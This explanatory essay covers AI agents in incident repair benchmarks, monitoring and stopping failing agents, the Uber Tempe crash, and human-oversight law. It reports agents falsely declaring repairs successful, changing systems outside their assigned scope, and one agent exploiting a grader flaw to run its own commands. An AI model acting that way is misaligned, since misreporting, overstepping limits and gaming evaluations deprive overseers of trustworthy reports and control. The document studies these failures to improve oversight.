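Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that average repair times are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. According to *measuring incidents*, one simulation made incidents 10% shorter, but the average did not reliably show the improvement. A rough calculation shows why. If the standard deviation of repair times is 1.5 times the average, comparing 100 incidents before a change with 100 after it gives a standard error of about 21% of the average. A company would need about 1,800 incidents in each period for a 10% improvement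 to be twice the standard error.

de Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, a 2025 conference talk, add that these averages create perverse incentives. For example, staff could improve theirs by recording more trivial incidents. *measuring incidents* nevertheless argues that companies should work out when durations are informative instead of abandoning them.

Timing the stages of a single incident is often more useful. Google's hosting failure lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google declared an incident 25 minutes after the alarm, and ending the errors took about five hours more, so the failure must have begun more than an hour before the alarm. This suggests that Google could have saved far more time by preparing a quick way to contain the failure than by declaring an incident sooner.

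### Can AI diagnose and repair failures?

AI agents can search logs much faster than people, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can also make the repair. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) planted faults in working copies of business software and gave agents an hour to fix them. An agent passed only if the service recovered while customers' requests kept arriving, the repair lasted, and the agent had changed only what it was allowed to. The best of the ten models, at its best setting, passed 64.3% of the time. The pass rate across all 3,000 trials was 35%.

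The agents often found the right repair but still failed. They typically took their first correct action within about three minutes, and in 55% of trials they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. In about half of the rest, the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy, for example because a backlog of requests hadn't cleared. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it made another change that undid a working repair.

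Like Google's speaker team, the agents tended to stop when the symptoms eased. Increasing their reasoning time from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, which could be chance, and more than doubled the cost. A separate program that monitored the service for longer before accepting a repair might help more.

Correct diagnoses can also be poorly supported. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found that in about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering enough evidence to confirm it. An engineer who relies on such answers may later act on a wrong one. In *SREGym* (2026), the success rate for diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and it fell for every agent when the researchers added misleading signals.

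Real incidents can overlap, which seems to make them much harder to handle. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. Agents had to group the alarms, find each cause and repair it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules without any AI came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. As the load grew, one agent went from about 4 incident reports per round to more than 35, but took hardly any more action.

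This was a very hard test. Tian and colleagues removed most faults after only 4 to 12 minutes, and a human team might not have repaired many in that time either. The researchers also used two fairly cheap models, with a budget of under $8 per run. The results are therefore better evidence that agents struggle with many faults at once than of how the best models would perform.

Fewer studies compare automated systems with people. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. They also cite a study in which AI chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

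A test that is easier to run has a model suggest a repair from the description of an incident. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 950 incident reports from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and found that the models tended to suggest generic actions. But it scored each answer by how closely its wording resembled the engineers' account. A model could score well with a fluent description of the wrong repair, or badly with a different repair that would have worked, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the suggestions were good.

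For now, the evidence favours using AI to search for causes and propose repairs, and using a person or a separate check to verify whether the service has recovered. Agents could safely do more where a repair is easy to reverse.

### Stopping an agent that is failing

AI agents can also fail. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch agents and either stop them or call a person. It recommends the strictest monitoring where mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse, or where the agent can choose from many tools. An agent that sends payments, for example, needs closer monitoring than one that drafts a timetable. The paper warns that monitors can cost as much to run as the agents, and that badly adjusted ones may overwhelm people with alarms. It does not record how well companies have stopped real agents.

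One method, which Anthropic uses for its programming agent, is to call in a person after several actions have been blocked. This works only if the monitor detects that the actions are wrong. In tests by Tian and colleagues, no agent attempted anything on the list of forbidden operations, but 35% of one agent's changes affected parts of the system outside the incident it was working on, and the list would not have caught those changes.

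Limits on the total effect of an agent's actions can catch some of what such a list misses. If an agent normally gives customers 20 refunds an hour, a separate program could suspend it at 60 without checking whether any particular refund was wrong. The limit has to cut off the agent's access, because one that only shows a number on a screen would repeat Knight's mistake. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In an early version of Fu and colleagues' test, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own commands on the machine that graded its work.

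Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do harm too. Suppose it is moving customer records by copying them, checking the copies and deleting the originals. If it stops after copying, the company has duplicates that are easy to remove, but if it has started deleting originals without checking the copies, some records may be lost. The people who set up the job can reduce this risk by having the agent record each step and wait for a separate check before deleting anything. Whoever stops it can then see how far it got and finish or undo the work by hand.

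## Who answers for a failure that a supervisor did not stop?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Prosecutors charged Vasquez over the death but did not charge Uber.

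### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents to prevent others, not to decide who is legally liable. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
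|---|---|
| 5.6 | At 44 mph, the car's radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle, but did not expect her to enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 | It switched back to "other", noticed that she was partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her. |
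| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency, but held off braking for a second. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel. The car was going 39 mph. |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that Herzberg was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them.

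Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. They had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking at that limit could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and had both systems working together.

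With these protections missing, the car depended on Vasquez in an emergency. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

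### What Uber failed to supervise

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make the recording easier. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also gave the driver an occasional reason to look away from the road and removed the colleague who might have objected if the driver used a phone.

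Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

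The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

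### How the criminal case ended

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a court ruling that could have set a precedent on who is liable when a driverless car kills someone.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyer's argument that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

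Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read staff messages on a work phone on her knee. Soon after the crash, she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. The camera did not show where her phone was during the drive. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts. The difference matters because a driver reading work messages would have been distracted partly by her employer.

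### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example is Three Mile Island, where newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full while the reactor was losing water. Managers had also known for weeks that a filter kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

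The Tempe crash fits the part of the idea about who bears the consequences of a failure. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although other people had decided to disable the Volvo's braking and remove the second employee. But Uber also faced some consequences, as it halted its tests on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation.

The part about limited control fits Vasquez's case less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with misleading readings, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a steering wheel and a brake pedal. She could have stopped the car even though she could not make the software recognise a pedestrian. Gizmodo quotes the county attorney saying that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle". On this view, someone who accepts a safety job, receives three weeks of training and knows the rules must still follow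 them when her employer is careless. Without that duty, Herzberg could not have relied on the person best placed to save her.

The question raised in the law journal is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Lack of time would be a good defence for a driver who had been watching the road and whose only warning was the alarm, a fifth of a second before impact, but it is a weaker one for a driver who would have had at least two seconds if she had been looking.

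Visual Expert, a human factors website, says the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The two findings seem to me compatible only in a limited sense. Vasquez would have prevented the crash if she had been paying attention, but Uber had no good reason to expect continuous attention.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and treats her watching a television programme as an example of the vigilance decrement. But the streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the tedium of that drive cannot explain it. Months of uneventful drives might explain it, as automation complacency. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, which suggests that another driver in her job might well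 have done the same. Punishing Vasquez may have been justified, but it did much less to protect other pedestrians than Uber's later changes to the car and the job.

Htin also describes supervisors with much less control. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't check its findings by looking harder at the scan. A social worker may be blamed for overriding a risk score if a child is hurt, or for following it if the score was biased. Elish's idea fits these jobs better than it fits the Tempe crash.

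### When a rule requiring oversight protects a bad system

Governments often allow an algorithm to inform decisions about bail, benefits or child protection on condition that a person has the final word. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on this kind of oversight. European data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, while Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

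Green objects that, according to most research, people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. As a result, he argues, the policies may do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and suppliers pass the blame to junior staff.

Suppose an agency uses an algorithm that gets 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong. Staff review every decision and fix 40 of the mistakes, but they also overturn 60 decisions that were right. The agency now makes 120 mistakes instead of 100, and it can still tell the public that a person checked every case.

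Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Green would not simply remove the human reviewers, because the algorithm would then decide alone.

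A long approval process under Green's proposal could leave people with worse decisions while they wait for evidence. Green acknowledges research in which algorithms made more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants. Public approval could also become a formality, especially if few people understand the evidence. And an agency may be unable to get good evidence about its own staff without a trial, so the proposal would work better if it allowed small, closely monitored trials.

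Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can create an illusion of control, but try to specify what would make it effective. Their disagreement with Green is partly about definitions. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement when a particular decision is made. Gaube and colleagues also include the work of developers who look for patterns of error over weeks and compliance staff who can order changes. Evidence that individual reviewers miss mistakes does not show that these other checks fail.

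### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of policing. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle safety law, so these rules would not have settled a case like the one in Tempe.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the supervisor must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The supervisor must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, since wrong advice still misled doctors in the Pakistani trial who had been trained in AI.

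Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

The Act does not specify how often supervisors must practise without the system, how many errors they must be able to catch, how many cases they may handle in an hour or when they must be retested. The American rules for reactor operators do set minimums for practice and testing. A single set of numbers would hardly suit both a recruiter and a radiologist, so some vagueness is understandable. But a deployer could train its staff once, let most of their skill fade over the following years, and still argue that it had complied. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test because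 nobody has turned the requirements into clear criteria.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

### Reporting serious incidents

Htin argues that courts should judge AI companies by negligence, using a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution even though

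B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a second person in a test car costs $60,000 a year, and a court values a death at $10 million. If the second person would prevent one death in every 200 years of driving by one car, the expected saving is $50,000 a year, and leaving them out is not negligent. If they would prevent one in every 100 years, the saving is $100,000, and it is.

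The answer depends on a probability that a single company usually cannot estimate from its own records, because serious failures are rare. Htin therefore wants companies to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a type of failure was on record, other companies could no longer claim they had not foreseen it.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

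California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful general AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt.

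Both laws leave out most of the near misses that Htin wants companies to report. If a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour and a second doctor happens to find it in time, the hospital may have learned something important about its supervisors, but neither law will usually require it to tell anyone.

### What a workable oversight role needs

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They treat oversight as two activities, monitoring and intervention, and list what people need for each. Applied to the Tempe crash, their main requirements look like this:

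| | What a supervisor needs | What Vasquez had |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission and a practical way to correct or stop the system | She could take control at any moment by steering or braking |
| Time | Long enough to notice a problem, judge it and act | Two to four seconds if she was watching the road, but 0.2 seconds after the alarm |
| Training | Knowledge of the task and of how the system fails, kept up over the years | Three weeks, including practice with dummy pedestrians, but no effective measures against complacency |
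| Information | Timely signs of trouble that are easy to notice and interpret | A clear view of the road, but no sign that the software kept reclassifying an object ahead or was holding back the brakes |

Gaube and colleagues add that supervisors must be willing to intervene, and that employers can undermine that willingness with targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. Supervisors who are measured by how many decisions they approve have little real authority to reject one.

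The framework also assigns work to people other than the supervisor. Vasquez was responsible for real-time oversight, which meant watching the road and taking over when necessary. She could not redesign the software or decide how many people sat in the car. Uber's managers could do both, and they could have used their cameras to discover that drivers were using phones. Arizona could have required a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before allowing the tests, as the NTSB later recommended. Each can answer for the decisions they controlled, and Vasquez's guilt does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

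Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. These exercises on paper show that the template can expose a gap in a plan, but they did not test whether it prevents accidents.

Real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and developers may have to build in limits beforehand. An organisation that uses such a system anyway should not be able to escape responsibility by naming an employee as the system's supervisor.
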